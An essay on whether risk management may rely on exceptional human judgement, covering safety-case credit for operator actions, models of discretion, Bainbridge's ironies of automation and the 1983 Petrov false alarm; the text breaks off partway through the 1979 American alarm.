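# Heroic Individuals in Risk Management: Should Safety Depend on Exceptional Human Judgement?

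## What it means for safety to depend on exceptional people

People who design and regulate dangerous systems disagree about whether safety may depend on exceptional human judgement. The question belongs to risk management, the work of identifying how a system can cause harm and deciding how to prevent it. It keeps coming up because an unusually able or stubborn person has sometimes prevented or limited the harm when a system failed. In 1983 Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet duty officer, correctly judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. In 1989 the crew of United Airlines Flight 232 lost all hydraulic controls on their DC-10 and used engine thrust to steer it to a runway, and many of those on board survived.

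One reaction to such stories is that a system which needs these people is badly designed. Software engineers have built that view into the Capability Maturity Model, which ranks how well organisations develop software. At its lowest level, according to the University of Washington's *CMM (Levels 1 and 2)*, "success depends on individual effort and heroics". James Reason, a psychologist best known for tracing accidents to organisations rather than individuals, offered an argument for the opposite reaction. He devoted a large part of *The Human Contribution* to people who rescued failing systems. According to AeroSafety World's review of the book, *Personal Qualities Make the 'System' Work* (2009), he worried that his own field had gone too far in treating people only as a risk to design around.

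Both sides tend to conflate two questions. The first is whether people should be free to overrule a procedure or a machine. The second is whether the argument that a system is safe may rely on their using that freedom well. One can answer yes to the first and no to the second.

### The terms

An operator, such as a pilot or a duty officer, runs or supervises a system while it is working. Discretion is a person's freedom to depart from the procedure or from the machine's output. An engineered safeguard, such as an automatic shutdown, is a physical, software or procedural feature that prevents or limits harm without requiring exceptional skill. A heroic recovery, a phrase from the subtitle of Reason's book, is the rescue of a failing system through skill, judgement or courage beyond what the job normally requires.

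Designers usually arrange several independent safeguards so that a single failure does not cause an accident, an approach called defence in depth. Reason's *Human error* (2000) divides these layers into those that rely on engineering, people or procedures, and compares each to a slice of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving. Harm gets through when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. By the time anyone attempts a heroic recovery, the other layers have usually failed, and the rescuer has become a single point of failure, meaning a part or person whose failure alone is enough to cause the accident.

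A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run. A credited action is a human action that the safety case depends on. An uncredited action may help, but the case must hold without it.

A clothes iron shows the difference between credited and uncredited actions. Suppose one model has no automatic cut-out. The claim that it is safe to own depends on the owner switching it off, so switching off is a credited action. A second model turns itself off after a few minutes without movement. Its owner should still switch it off, and most owners do, but the maker's safety argument holds even if the owner forgets, so switching off is uncredited. Neighbours have sometimes done braver things than climb in through a window because they smelled smoke, but nobody would accept the prospect of such a rescue as a reason to sell the first iron.

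An action is therefore credited in a safety argument if the conclusion would no longer hold without it. An American nuclear standard, *Criteria for safety-related operator actions*, applies this test to what operators do after the kinds of accident that designers planned for. Required actions start or adjust safety equipment so that it reaches the minimum acceptable performance. Optional actions may improve on that, but the consequences must be acceptable even if nobody takes them. The standard also has a category of unplanned actions for situations that nobody foresaw, which includes most heroic recoveries.

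### Credit, removal and discretion

Arguments about heroic people involve three separate claims. The first is that no safety case should count on rare skill. The second is that people should be removed from the system altogether because they make mistakes. The third is that people should keep discretion as an extra margin, beyond what the safety case has already shown.

The claim about credit does not apply to ordinary skill. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers take credit for a crew's action if the action needs no exceptional skill or strength and does not jeopardise the crew's other safety tasks. Another of Reason's examples, an Air Canada Boeing 767 that ran out of fuel and glided to a disused airfield at Gimli, shows what this excludes. By chance, the captain was a skilled glider pilot and the copilot had flown from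 Gimli. AeroSafety World quotes Reason as putting the odds of that pairing at "almost infinitesimally small", so no manufacturer could rely on it in a safety case.

A rule about credit limits what the safety case may assume, not what people may do on the day, so it does not imply that the captain should have had less freedom. In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) restated a policy that leaves operators free to step in and make a plant safe, but does not let its owner count on them in place of the automatic equipment that keeps the plant within its safety limits.

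The NRC issued that notice because more reactor owners were relying on operators for actions that the approved design left to automatic equipment, or were changing how long operators had to respond. Some reliance on operators was normal. In 1978, according to the NRC's *Item B-17*, existing plants needed operators to respond to certain disturbances, and at some reactors operators had to switch the emergency cooling by hand from injecting stored water to recirculating it after a pipe break. At Salem Unit 2, this switch began when an alarm showed the storage tank running low, and it combined automatic valves with more than ten manual steps. In 1996 the owner changed the emergency procedures, assuming that operators had 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small break. The NRC found too little evidence that operators could do so in the worst case, in which a valve failed to close automatically.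 The plant's simulator could not reproduce that fault, the trials with crews left out the extra steps it would require, and the analysis ignored credible operator mistakes.

Although nobody at Salem had asked for exceptional operators, the safety case may implicitly depend on them if nobody has shown that an ordinary crew can finish in time with a stuck valve. The best practical argument for removing people is that once a capable person is present, somebody will be tempted to rely on her. The same temptation is a reason to police the credit that safety cases take for human actions, as the NRC did. Higgins, O'Hara and colleagues later wrote guidance for NRC reviewers on changes to credited human actions.

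A safety case that takes no credit for operators' actions must still account for the harm those actions could do. At another plant, Prairie Island, tests in 1995 showed that an emergency water intake could not deliver the flow that the design required after an earthquake. The owner's remedy relied partly on operators shutting off nonessential cooling loads. The NRC objected that operators might skip a step or take a wrong one and so create a failure that nobody had analysed. The same concern explains a rule in a standard that the NRC uses for such reviews, which allows operators to perform a safety-related action only where one mistaken manipulation would not breach the design requirements.

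### Ten emergencies

Why refuse credit to rare skill, if it has worked before? An illustration with invented numbers helps. Suppose that 80% of the people who might be on duty would make the right call in an emergency. For one emergency that may sound tolerable. If ten independent emergencies each find a person drawn at random from the rota, the probability that all ten end well is

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107,

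or about 11%. The chance of a clean record drops below one half at the fourth emergency. For a 90% chance of getting through all ten, about 99% of the people on the rota would have to be capable of the right call, and a skill that 99% of the staff possess is no longer exceptional.

This calculation assumes that the ten endings are independent. If the same person faced all ten emergencies and always decided the same way, there would be an 80% chance of ten good endings and a 20% chance of ten bad ones. The expected number of bad endings is two in either case.

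Training can increase the share of staff who can make a difficult recovery. Reason argued that the ingredients of heroic recovery do not come "out of the blue", and that organisations have to select people for them and then train and support them. A manoeuvre that only one pilot in five can fly this year might be routine after a decade of simulator sessions. A safety case could then credit it, but only once there is evidence that ordinary pilots can do it.

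### When discretion helps

The case for discretion as an extra margin needs a different calculation, because people sometimes interfere with a system that is working properly. The numbers are again invented. Let f be the probability that a safeguard fails in a given case, c the probability that a person catches the failure, and w the probability that the person wrongly intervenes in a sound case. Without discretion, the probability of a bad outcome is f. With discretion it is f·(1 − c) + (1 − f)·w, which adds the failures that nobody caught to the sound cases that somebody spoiled. If both do equal harm, discretion helps only when

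f·c > (1 − f)·w.

If f = 0.0001 and c = 0.9, the safeguard fails once in 10,000 cases and the person catches nine in ten of those failures. The table compares a person who wrongly intervenes once in 1,000 sound cases with one who does so once in 100,000.

| Per million cases | Failures not caught | Sound cases spoiled | Total bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discretion | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Discretion, w = 0.001 | 10 | about 1,000 | about 1,010 |
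| Discretion, w = 0.00001 | 10 | about 10 | about 20 |

The first person catches nearly every failure but still makes matters ten times worse, while the second removes four fifths of the bad outcomes. The break-even point is about one wrong intervention per 11,000 sound cases. When failures are rare, avoiding wrong interventions matters far more than detecting more failures. Even if the first person caught every failure (c = 1), she would prevent 100 bad outcomes and cause about 1,000.

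As engineering improves, a person must make even fewer wrong interventions to do more good than harm. If the designers cut f to 0.00001, the restrained person who was useful at the higher failure rate catches 9 failures in a million cases but spoils 10 sound ones. Whether to remove people or leave them discretion therefore depends on f, c and w in the particular system, but the objection to crediting rare skill holds whatever those values are.

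The same formula covers human oversight, in which a person monitors an automated system and can correct or stop it. Here c depends on whether the overseer notices a problem and is willing to act on it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong, lowers c. An overseer who catches almost nothing can still do damage through w.

The model leaves out at least two important things, and one is that the two kinds of error rarely do equal harm. If an uncaught failure destroys an aircraft and a wrong intervention causes only an unnecessary diversion, even the trigger-happy person in the table is worth having, as long as the crash is more than about eleven times as bad as the diversion. Where a wrong intervention could itself cause the catastrophe, the difference in harm counts against intervening so readily.

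People also mostly intervene when something looks odd. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning sign accompanies every failure but only one in 1,000 sound cases, and that people intervene only when they see it. Per million cases, they face 100 real failures and about 1,000 false alarms. If they catch 90 of the failures and wrongly intervene in 5% of the false alarms, they spoil about 50 sound cases, so discretion helps. A 5% error rate would be far too high across all cases, but it is good enough here because the sign has already screened out nearly all the sound ones. A designer who wants useful discretion might therefore do better to improve the warning signs than to look for better people.

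### Why famous rescues mislead

Real values for c and w are hard to obtain. The FAA does not currently consider it feasible to assess flight crews' errors quantitatively. The record of famous rescues is a badly biased sample for estimating c.

A crew's improvisation is celebrated if they land safely, but it may well be recorded as human error in an accident report if they crash. Reason wrote that blame settles on individuals partly because blaming them is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, suits managers and, at least in Britain, is legally more convenient. His example of unsafe acts at the controls was Chernobyl, where operators violated procedures and switched off one safety system after another. They were also acting on their own judgement, but Chernobyl isn't retold as a story about the value of discretion.

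Estimating c requires data on every failure in which somebody could have acted, including those where the attempt failed. If fifty crews meet the same failure and five save the aircraft, the true c is 0.1, but someone who reads only about those five will put it close to 1. A famous rescue does show that recovery was possible and that no safeguards were left by the time it began.

Small corrections are also poorly recorded. When a pilot notices a wrong digit and retypes it, or a nurse queries a dose before anyone prepares it, usually no one writes anything down. Reason, borrowing from the organisational theorist Karl Weick, called reliability "a dynamic non-event", dynamic because people keep making timely adjustments, and a non-event because success rarely draws attention. Safety researchers disagree about how much these small corrections matter. If they are common, judging people by famous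 rescues overestimates what they can do in an emergency, and judging them by accident files underestimates what they do on an ordinary shift. Estimating w is also difficult, because a needless intervention that does little damage may leave no trace, and after a successful intervention it is often impossible to prove that the accident would otherwise have happened.

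## The dispute among safety researchers over human variability

In safety research, human variability means the differences in how people do the same work from one occasion to the next. Examples include a pilot skipping a check because he is late and a nurse departing from routine because something looks wrong. Researchers have argued for decades about whether organisations should reduce this variability or rely on it.

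### Variability as a safeguard

In *Individual and Collective Mindfulness*, a chapter of *The Human Contribution*, Reason used "human-as-hazard" for the view that people mainly endanger a system through errors and violations. Managers who hold this view try to make behaviour uniform through procedures, automation and layers of defence. Reason contrasted this view with one of the human as hero, who rescues an imperfectly designed system.

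Reason argued that designers cannot foresee every situation, so procedures sometimes fit badly and people make small adjustments to compensate. Managers who restrict staff to actions approved in advance prevent some bad adjustments and all of the good ones. He wrote that such managers are "undermining the system's most important safeguards". He cited heroic recoveries as evidence, although famous rescues are a biased sample.

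A less dramatic case in the same chapter is a better example. A surgeon operating on a newborn's heart forgot to remove a swab. The scrub nurse's count came up one short and she said so repeatedly, but the surgeon carried on while the swab pressed on a coronary artery. After ten minutes she said she would hand over no more sutures or instruments. The surgeon had to stop and look, and he found the swab. Finding it took both a routine procedure, the count that alerted the nurse, and her discretion in refusing to go on doing her normal job.

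The organisational theorists Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld made a similar distinction in 1999 to explain high-reliability organisations, which do hazardous work with few serious accidents. They separated what people do from how people notice and interpret trouble. In an ordinary efficient organisation, they argued, activity is stable but people's understanding of events varies, as becomes obvious just before and after a serious accident. In a high-reliability organisation, activity varies with circumstances while the ways of noticing trouble stay the same. That variation provides the constant adjustment behind Weick's "dynamic non-event". According to *High-Reliability Health Care*, everyone in such organisations looks for small problems and reports them while they are still easy to fix, and nobody is satisfied with a long run without accidents. Weick and his colleagues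 were therefore defending variation in how people respond, provided that they share a strict habit of looking for trouble.

### What the high-reliability studies left out

Researchers developed these ideas by studying aircraft carriers, American air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams. They saw these organisations' good safety records as a challenge to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who had argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that have two properties. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts interact in ways nobody can fully anticipate. The second is tight coupling, which means that trouble spreads before operators can understand it.

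Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, replied that the organisations in the studies had neither property. Air traffic control divides the sky into sectors and keeps aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct their mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can postpone flying in bad weather. People in these organisations had time to use their judgement because the work was designed to allow it.

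The carriers also show discretion designed well, because the Navy has given it to people where a wrong intervention does little harm. Even the lowest-ranking seaman may abort a landing, but, as Dulac and colleagues pointed out, junior crew cannot make the opposite decision. A mistaken abort usually means the pilot has to come round again, whereas failing to make a necessary one could destroy the aircraft.

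Individual initiative is more dangerous in a tightly coupled system. Before the ferry accident at Zeebrugge, different people made decisions about the vessel, harbour, cargo and timetable without knowing how their choices would affect one another. Each decision could look reasonable to the person making it, and telling them to take more initiative would not have given them the missing information.

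Dulac and colleagues also objected to the word "reliability". Engineers call a component reliable if it does what its specification requires. Dulac and colleagues describe an operator who breaks a procedure to prevent an accident as "unreliable but safe", whereas the operators at Three Mile Island contributed to an accident by following their training. An organisation that rewards reliability in the engineer's sense might punish an operator for breaking a procedure even when doing so prevents an accident.

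The research also lacks a comparison. The researchers chose organisations with good records and described their habits, but to show that the habits produced the records, they would also need to look for organisations with the same habits and bad records. Leveson has since claimed that organisations which followed high-reliability principles "religiously" had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and she cites the inquiries into the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. A defender of the theory would answer that these companies only professed the principles, and Leveson's brief remark does not settle the matter.

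### Safety-II and the case for design

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel developed the defence of variability into a general programme. In a 2014 book he named the prevailing approach Safety-I and proposed Safety-II as a better one. He argued that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments, so an organisation that tries to prevent failures by suppressing those adjustments will lose successes too. Leveson's *Safety-III* reproduces his comparison and adds an alternative that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its managers and regulators.

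| | Safety-I, as Hollnagel describes it | Safety-II | Safety-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of safety | Having very little go wrong | Having as much as possible go right | Freedom from losses that the people affected find unacceptable |
| View of people | Mostly a liability or hazard | A resource that makes the system flexible | Flexible when the design allows it |
| View of variability | Harmful, so prevent it | Inevitable and useful, so monitor and manage it | Usually reasonable, so design the system to stay safe when it occurs |
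| What investigators look for | Causes of failure | How work normally succeeds, and then how it fails | Why the controls did not prevent the loss |

Leveson says that Safety-I has never been standard practice in any industry. Hospitals sterilise instruments without waiting for an outbreak, and engineers have tried to anticipate accidents for at least a century. She also denies that engineers regard people mainly as hazards. She writes that they keep people in systems to deal with events that no one could specify in advance.

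Her argument about prevention is stronger than her argument about attitudes. Reason described managers who equated variability with unreliability. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019), themselves critics of Safety-II, wrote in *Variability* that designers of early industrial systems saw humans as a problem and that some operating procedures still read like computer programs. Hollnagel may have been wrong to call Safety-I the prevailing approach, but the attitude he described did exist.

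Leveson also objects that "things that go right" is too vague to guide anyone. A chemical plant that meets its daily quota has done something right even if it is also polluting the neighbourhood, and its output and pollution may rise together. She wants engineers to start from hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss. The best remedy is to eliminate the hazard, the next best is to make it rarer, and the last resort is to limit the damage.

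Hospital tubing shows the difference. If the tubes for medicine, oxygen and liquid food all share one type of connector, sooner or later somebody will join the wrong pair. Connectors that fit only the right tube eliminate the hazard, whereas a policy on checking tubes makes the mistake rarer. If somebody does connect the wrong tubes, detecting and reversing the mistake may still save the patient. Eliminating the hazard means giving up universal connectors, which are cheaper and more convenient.

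Leveson accepts that people rescue systems. She argues, crediting the engineer Jens Rasmussen, that they can do so only if the system is designed to alert them when something is wrong, give them accurate information in time to act, and provide some means of control. A doctor who recognises a bad drug reaction needs an alternative drug within reach. Hospitals buy backup generators because even very resourceful staff cannot be expected to cope without power. On this view, much of what looks like a rescuer's personal quality depends on what an engineer provided years earlier.

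Leveson and Hollnagel disagree about restricting human variability. She quotes him as saying that organisations cannot prevent failures by constraining variability, because the constraint would also affect the outcomes they want. Leveson's counterexample is the locked cockpit door, which keeps attackers out. In the Germanwings crash, the copilot locked the captain out and flew the aircraft into a mountain. Hollnagel is right that the restriction also did harm, but it doesn't follow that airlines should leave the door open. They have to compare the danger of attackers with the danger of a pilot locking out a colleague, and Leveson judges attackers to be more likely.

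### When the first error may be the last

Advocates of Safety-II want organisations to learn from the adjustments people make at work. Ale and colleagues object that this is a form of trial and error, because something must deviate before anyone can correct it. This is tolerable when the deviation spoils a batch of paint, but when it releases a toxic cloud, the correction comes too late for the people nearby. Ale and colleagues argue that Safety-II relies on the assumption that variations will stay within the range from which recovery is possible. They make a similar objection to loose talk of resilience, because a society's ability to rebuild a collapsed bridge is no reason to accept a high chance of collapse.

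People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. Rasmussen argued that people under pressure to be efficient drift towards the limits of safe behaviour, and Leveson adds that they usually discover where the limit was by crossing it. If nothing happens when they do, they conclude that the shortcut is safe. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, hundreds of times before a design flaw and changes in how they worked led to a massive overdose.

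The collision of two airliners on a runway at Tenerife in 1977 shows how reasonable adjustments can combine. Air traffic managers had diverted aircraft to a small airfield, a captain and copilot differed greatly in experience, controllers had limited English, and the crews were preparing to take off in poor visibility. Ale and colleagues observe that people in aviation treated each of these as normal, and that each could count as intelligent coping. Nobody there was well placed to see their combined effect.

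The objection applies to some defenders of discretion more than others. Weick himself thought that high-reliability organisations could not learn by trial and error alone, and that they substitute imagination, stories and simulations. Dulac and colleagues replied that this sounds like less rigorous hazard analysis. The objection also does not apply to someone who improvises once, in an emergency that the analysts missed. She is the last barrier, and an organisation can value her without waiting for accidents to learn from.

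A more lasting worry is cost-cutting. If managers assume that people will cope, they save money by not analysing possible failures or installing equipment to prevent them. Some dangers that an analysis would have found then come as surprises. The NRC had seen the same temptation among reactor owners, who relied more and more on their operators.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Even when the equipment provides the right information and controls, the operator may be unable to use them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained how automation itself can cause this. She wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

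She begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and automates as much of their work as possible. The designer's own mistakes then cause trouble. The designer also leaves operators the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary set. Operators must typically watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from automatic controls requires manual skill, which fades without use. Studies of process operators had found that experienced operators can move a plant to a new output level smoothly and with few actions, while novices make the output swing above and below the target. Bainbridge argued that after years of watching a screen, an expert may have become a novice again. If the plant then behaves oddly, the operator cannot easily tell whether it has a fault or he has misjudged a correction. Yet operators usually have to take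 over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation requires.

Knowledge also fades, since people remember best what they use often. They come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results. Some of Bainbridge's contemporaries feared that automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over after a sudden failure lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant and has to act on very little information.

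Experiments on vigilance have shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that operators must judge the decisions of a computer that the designer installed because it makes better decisions than they do. More recently, researchers have run experiments on how well people oversee AI systems.

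Training is the obvious remedy. Because a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has imagined, trainers have to teach general strategies. Operators get daily practice at a plant with frequent alarms but almost none at one that hardly ever fails. The most successful automated systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training people, which Bainbridge called perhaps the final irony. The psychologist Keith Duncan made the same point about reliable plants in 1987. Macroresilience's *Deskilling and The Cul-de-Sac of Near Perfect Automation* (2013) quotes him alongside Reason's restatement of the problem.

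Operators get less practice at taking over as automatic control becomes more reliable. In a hypothetical plant where an operator runs 500 batches a year and the control fails once in 10,000 batches, she will take over about once in 20 years. If engineers make the control ten times more reliable, she will take over once in 200 years, which is effectively never.

This changes the earlier calculation about discretion, which treated the safeguard's failure rate, f, and the chance that a person catches a failure, c, as independent. If Bainbridge is right, lowering f tends to lower c as well. With f at 0.00001, c at 0.9 and wrong interventions in one of every 100,000 sound cases, there were about 11 bad outcomes per million cases, compared with 10 without discretion. If lack of practice reduces c to 0.3, the total rises to about 17.

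Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever that is simple and cheap, rather than concluding that designers should hand control back to people. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost. If engineers could not supply one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, she suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers would not take that idea seriously. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Those operators may have been keeping in practice for an emergency.

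### Different work needs different rules

The right mix of rules and expertise also depends on whether an organisation can refuse dangerous work. Vincent and Amalberti (2016) used this point in *Approaches to Safety* to question whether health care should simply copy commercial aviation. They described three models, each with its own way of managing risk.

| | Ultra-adaptive | High-reliability | Ultra-safe |
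|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Deep-sea fishing, combat, trauma care | Firefighting, merchant shipping, scheduled surgery | Airlines, nuclear power, blood transfusion |
| Who has authority | Individual experts | The team | Regulators and supervisors |
| Rules | A small core | Procedures that the team can adapt together | Procedures for both routine work and emergencies |
| Training | Working beside experts | Rehearsing flexible routines as a team | Practising set routines until staff are interchangeable |
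| What it gains | The ability to work where conditions keep changing | Flexibility, with colleagues checking one another | Very low accident rates |
| What it gives up | Safety, since accidents are common | Freedom for individuals to act alone | Work in bad conditions, and most improvisation |

Airlines owe their safety record partly to good procedures and partly to refusing to fly in the most dangerous conditions, as European airlines did when an Icelandic volcano erupted in 2010. A deep-sea fishing skipper, by contrast, may deliberately go out in the riskiest conditions because the most profitable catch is there. A trauma team cannot turn away the hardest cases, so a hospital that copied airline procedures should not expect the same results.

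Vincent and Amalberti estimate that the best and worst performers within any one model differ in safety by a factor of about 10. Fatal accident rates in deep-sea fishing vary by a factor of 4 among French shipowners and by a factor of 9 worldwide. In statistics from early 2011, airlines had 0.63 accidents per million departures in Western countries and 7.41 in African ones, a ratio of about 12. An industry can therefore become much safer without changing its model, but beyond some point it would have to change the work itself.

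Ultra-safe organisations come closest to following the principle that a safety case should not depend on rare skill. Ideally, their crews can handle even an engine fire without exceptional expertise. High-reliability teams depend more on skill and judgement, but they too are wary of individual exploits outside the team's usual repertoire. Only the ultra-adaptive model depends on outstanding individuals, and Vincent and Amalberti call its accident statistics "appalling".

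The boundaries between the models are not sharp. Fighter pilots work in an almost ultra-safe way in peacetime and an adaptive one in combat, and some keep improvising after they come home. A surgical team may follow the high-reliability model on a Tuesday morning but have to improvise on a Sunday night, when senior staff and laboratory services are unavailable. *Electronic ordering and the management of treatment interdependencies*, a study of children's chemotherapy, also treats the models as points on a continuum, which clinical settings combine in different ways. Managers can sometimes reduce the need for improvisation, for example by giving emergency and scheduled operations to separate teams so that emergencies don't disrupt planned work.

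### Where the schools disagree

Much of the disagreement between Leveson and Hollnagel is about emphasis. Both want people to stay in the system, and both expect them to depart from a procedure that no longer fits the situation. Surfing Complexity, a blog that compared Leveson with researchers who share Hollnagel's outlook, concluded that depending on human adaptation is dangerous and inevitable, which either camp could accept.

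Leveson wants safety built into the design, yet she writes that engineers usually count on operators "not to blindly follow procedures when they are unsafe". There is some tension here, because that sounds like taking credit for operators' discretion. Her requirements for a successful rescue suggest a way to resolve this. The safety case could take credit for the information, the controls and a trained response that ordinary staff have shown they can perform, and treat anything more ingenious as a bonus it doesn't rely on.

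One substantive disagreement is about how much designers can foresee. Leveson writes, in an unpublished paper quoted in a reader's comment on the blog, that it is "usually possible to predict the emergent behavior" of an engineered system, meaning behaviour that arises from the interaction of its parts. Her opponents think that every design will be incomplete. If she is right, most heroic recoveries point to a hazard that better analysis would have found, and the main response should be to fix the design. If her opponents are right, organisations must also prepare people for emergencies that no analysis will reveal. Leveson accepts that designing for the unforeseen may not always be possible, so the two sides differ over how often analysis fails. Famous cases are poor evidence for either side because almost any hazard looks foreseeable afterwards.

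The two sides also disagree about how much researchers can learn from work that goes well. Leveson thinks they can learn very little, and the Therac-25 partly supports her, since hundreds of uneventful treatments did not prove the machine safe. But researchers who study only accidents cannot tell how often staff break the same rules when nothing goes wrong. Suppose investigators find a broken rule in 80% of accidents. If staff also break that rule on 80% of uneventful shifts, the finding does not show that breaking it makes an accident more likely. Ale and colleagues call this the denominator problem, and on this narrow point it favours Hollnagel. Researchers building a Dutch model of occupational risk had to survey large numbers of workers about how far they followed the rules, because accident records did not cover the days without accidents.

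## The Soviet false alarm of 1983

People who want humans to stay in charge of dangerous machines often cite Stanislav Petrov. In the popular version of his story, a Soviet computer reported an American nuclear attack, Petrov refused to believe it, and his refusal prevented a war. The evidence for the false alarm and his refusal is good, but specialists disagree about what his superiors would have done if he had believed the report, and therefore about whether he prevented a war.

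### The night of 26 September

In 1983 the Soviet Union had two ways of detecting an American missile attack. Radars around its borders could pick up warheads as they rose above the horizon, giving leaders up to 15 minutes to respond. A new satellite network, Oko, watched American bases for the glare of missile exhaust and might extend the warning to 30 minutes. The staff of Petrov's bunker south of Moscow had to validate the satellites' warnings before forwarding them to the main early-warning command centre, according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001).

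Petrov knew the equipment unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as a software engineer who spent most of his time refining Oko's programs and also worked regular 12-hour shifts in the bunker. The military had put Oko into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready. The political situation was also tense. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks before the alarm.

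Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a screen showed the word "launch". The system then reported four more launches, the display changed to "missile strike", and the computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. Petrov's instructions were to base his decision on the computer's readouts. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that no rule limited how long he could think, but that every second of delay used up time his leaders needed. He telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only after 23 minutes without an explosion.

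Petrov gave several reasons over the years for doubting the alert, some better than others. He expected an American attack to be massive and thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. This was a sound inference, because a fault was far more likely than a real attack to show so few. He also found it suspicious that the alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks so cleanly, and he knew that the system had flaws. Finally, other operators told him that they had registered no missiles. If they were watching the ground radars, their report was worth little at that stage because, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* points out, those radars would have picked up real missiles only minutes later. Petrov put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50.

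Petrov reported the alarm as a malfunction, although some accounts say he disobeyed orders by keeping it to himself. His contribution was a judgement about an alarm that others could also see, since the General Staff probably knew about it already. Forden and colleagues think the computer may have forwarded the warnings automatically, because Petrov remembered the General Staff calling him for more information.

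The likely cause was sunlight. Oko's satellites viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which its designers chose so that the atmosphere would absorb stray light. Near the autumn equinox, however, the Sun, the missile base at Malmstrom in Montana and the satellite monitoring it lined up. High clouds over the base, above most of the absorbing air, could then have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensor, and new "launches" appeared as different clouds caught the light. Forden and colleagues offer this as their best guess. If they are right, no component had broken, and the viewing angle meant to reduce stray light had helped to cause the alarm.

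The military investigated Petrov afterwards. He believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat because blaming him was easier than admitting that the authorities had rushed flawed hardware into service. He said he was reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook, but Messmer (2025) writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* that the reprimand was for failing to follow protocol. Petrov said nothing in public about the incident for ten years, and he received international awards only after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

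Petrov thought that a different officer would have raised the alarm. He was the only one on his team with a civilian education, and he told the BBC that his colleagues "were taught to give and obey orders". Writers on military AI have often adopted this view. CNAS's *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017), an opinion piece from an American security think tank, is one example. The view remains Petrov's opinion, because none of his colleagues had to make the same decision that night. If he was right, the correct call depended on who was on duty, as in the earlier calculation about duty officers.

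### Would there have been a war?

Some arms-control specialists doubt the popular account, which assumes that the Soviet Union would have launched its missiles on a warning alone. They say that launching on warning was American practice, which people wrongly attribute to the Soviet Union. Soviet planners had built their forces to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, because geography left them too little warning time to do much else. In the 1980s they were working towards launching while an attack was still under way, but even then they would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

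Petrov was also near the bottom of a long chain of command. Above him were the command centres of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff, and then the political leadership. The sceptics argue that the General Staff and the leadership would at most have responded to a satellite alarm by issuing a preliminary command, which readied the forces to retaliate without launching anything.

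Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, disagreed with the sceptics. He thought that leaders would decide to retaliate if their officers told them an attack had begun and they had only a couple of minutes to respond. The sceptics know the Soviet procedures in detail, and those procedures are better evidence than a general worry about what frightened leaders might do. Yet nobody has observed those leaders in that position, and written doctrine cannot show for certain how they would have behaved.

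The levels above Petrov were also not fully independent of each other. As an invented example, if each of three command centres had an 80% chance of spotting a false alarm and judged independently, all three would miss it 0.2³ = 0.8% of the time. If all three relied on the same satellite data and the same assurance from below, the figure could be close to 20%. The radars provided the most valuable separate check. They should have started to detect warheads about 15 minutes into a real attack, and on this night they would have detected none.

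Even without a Soviet launch, a confirmed alarm could have done harm, because American forces might have noticed Soviet preparations and begun their own. The Harvard Crimson's *How likely is accidental nuclear war* raised the same worry about the American side, where mistaken preparations after an alarm could provoke a Soviet attack. Petrov therefore probably reduced the risk of war, but the evidence falls well short of showing that he alone prevented a nuclear exchange.

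The Soviet plan to retaliate after an attack also bears on whether he chose well.

| | The attack is real | The alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Petrov reports a malfunction | Leaders may lose minutes of warning, but surviving forces can retaliate | Senior officers have a reason to stand down |
| Petrov confirms an attack | Leaders get their warning | Senior officers must find the error under pressure |

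If the alarm was equally likely to be real or false, the right choice depended on which mistake would be worse. Soviet forces did not need to launch before the missiles landed, so wrongly reporting a malfunction would have done less harm than in a country that planned to launch on warning. This posture weakens the claim that Petrov saved the world, but it also makes his decision look more sensible.

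### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

American warning centres had similar scares, and no individual became famous for resolving them. On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The U.S. Space Force traces the alarm to a simulation of a world war, run on a backup computer to test new warning software. Simulated data reached the live system for three minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that officers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, took eight minutes to conclude that no attack was under way.

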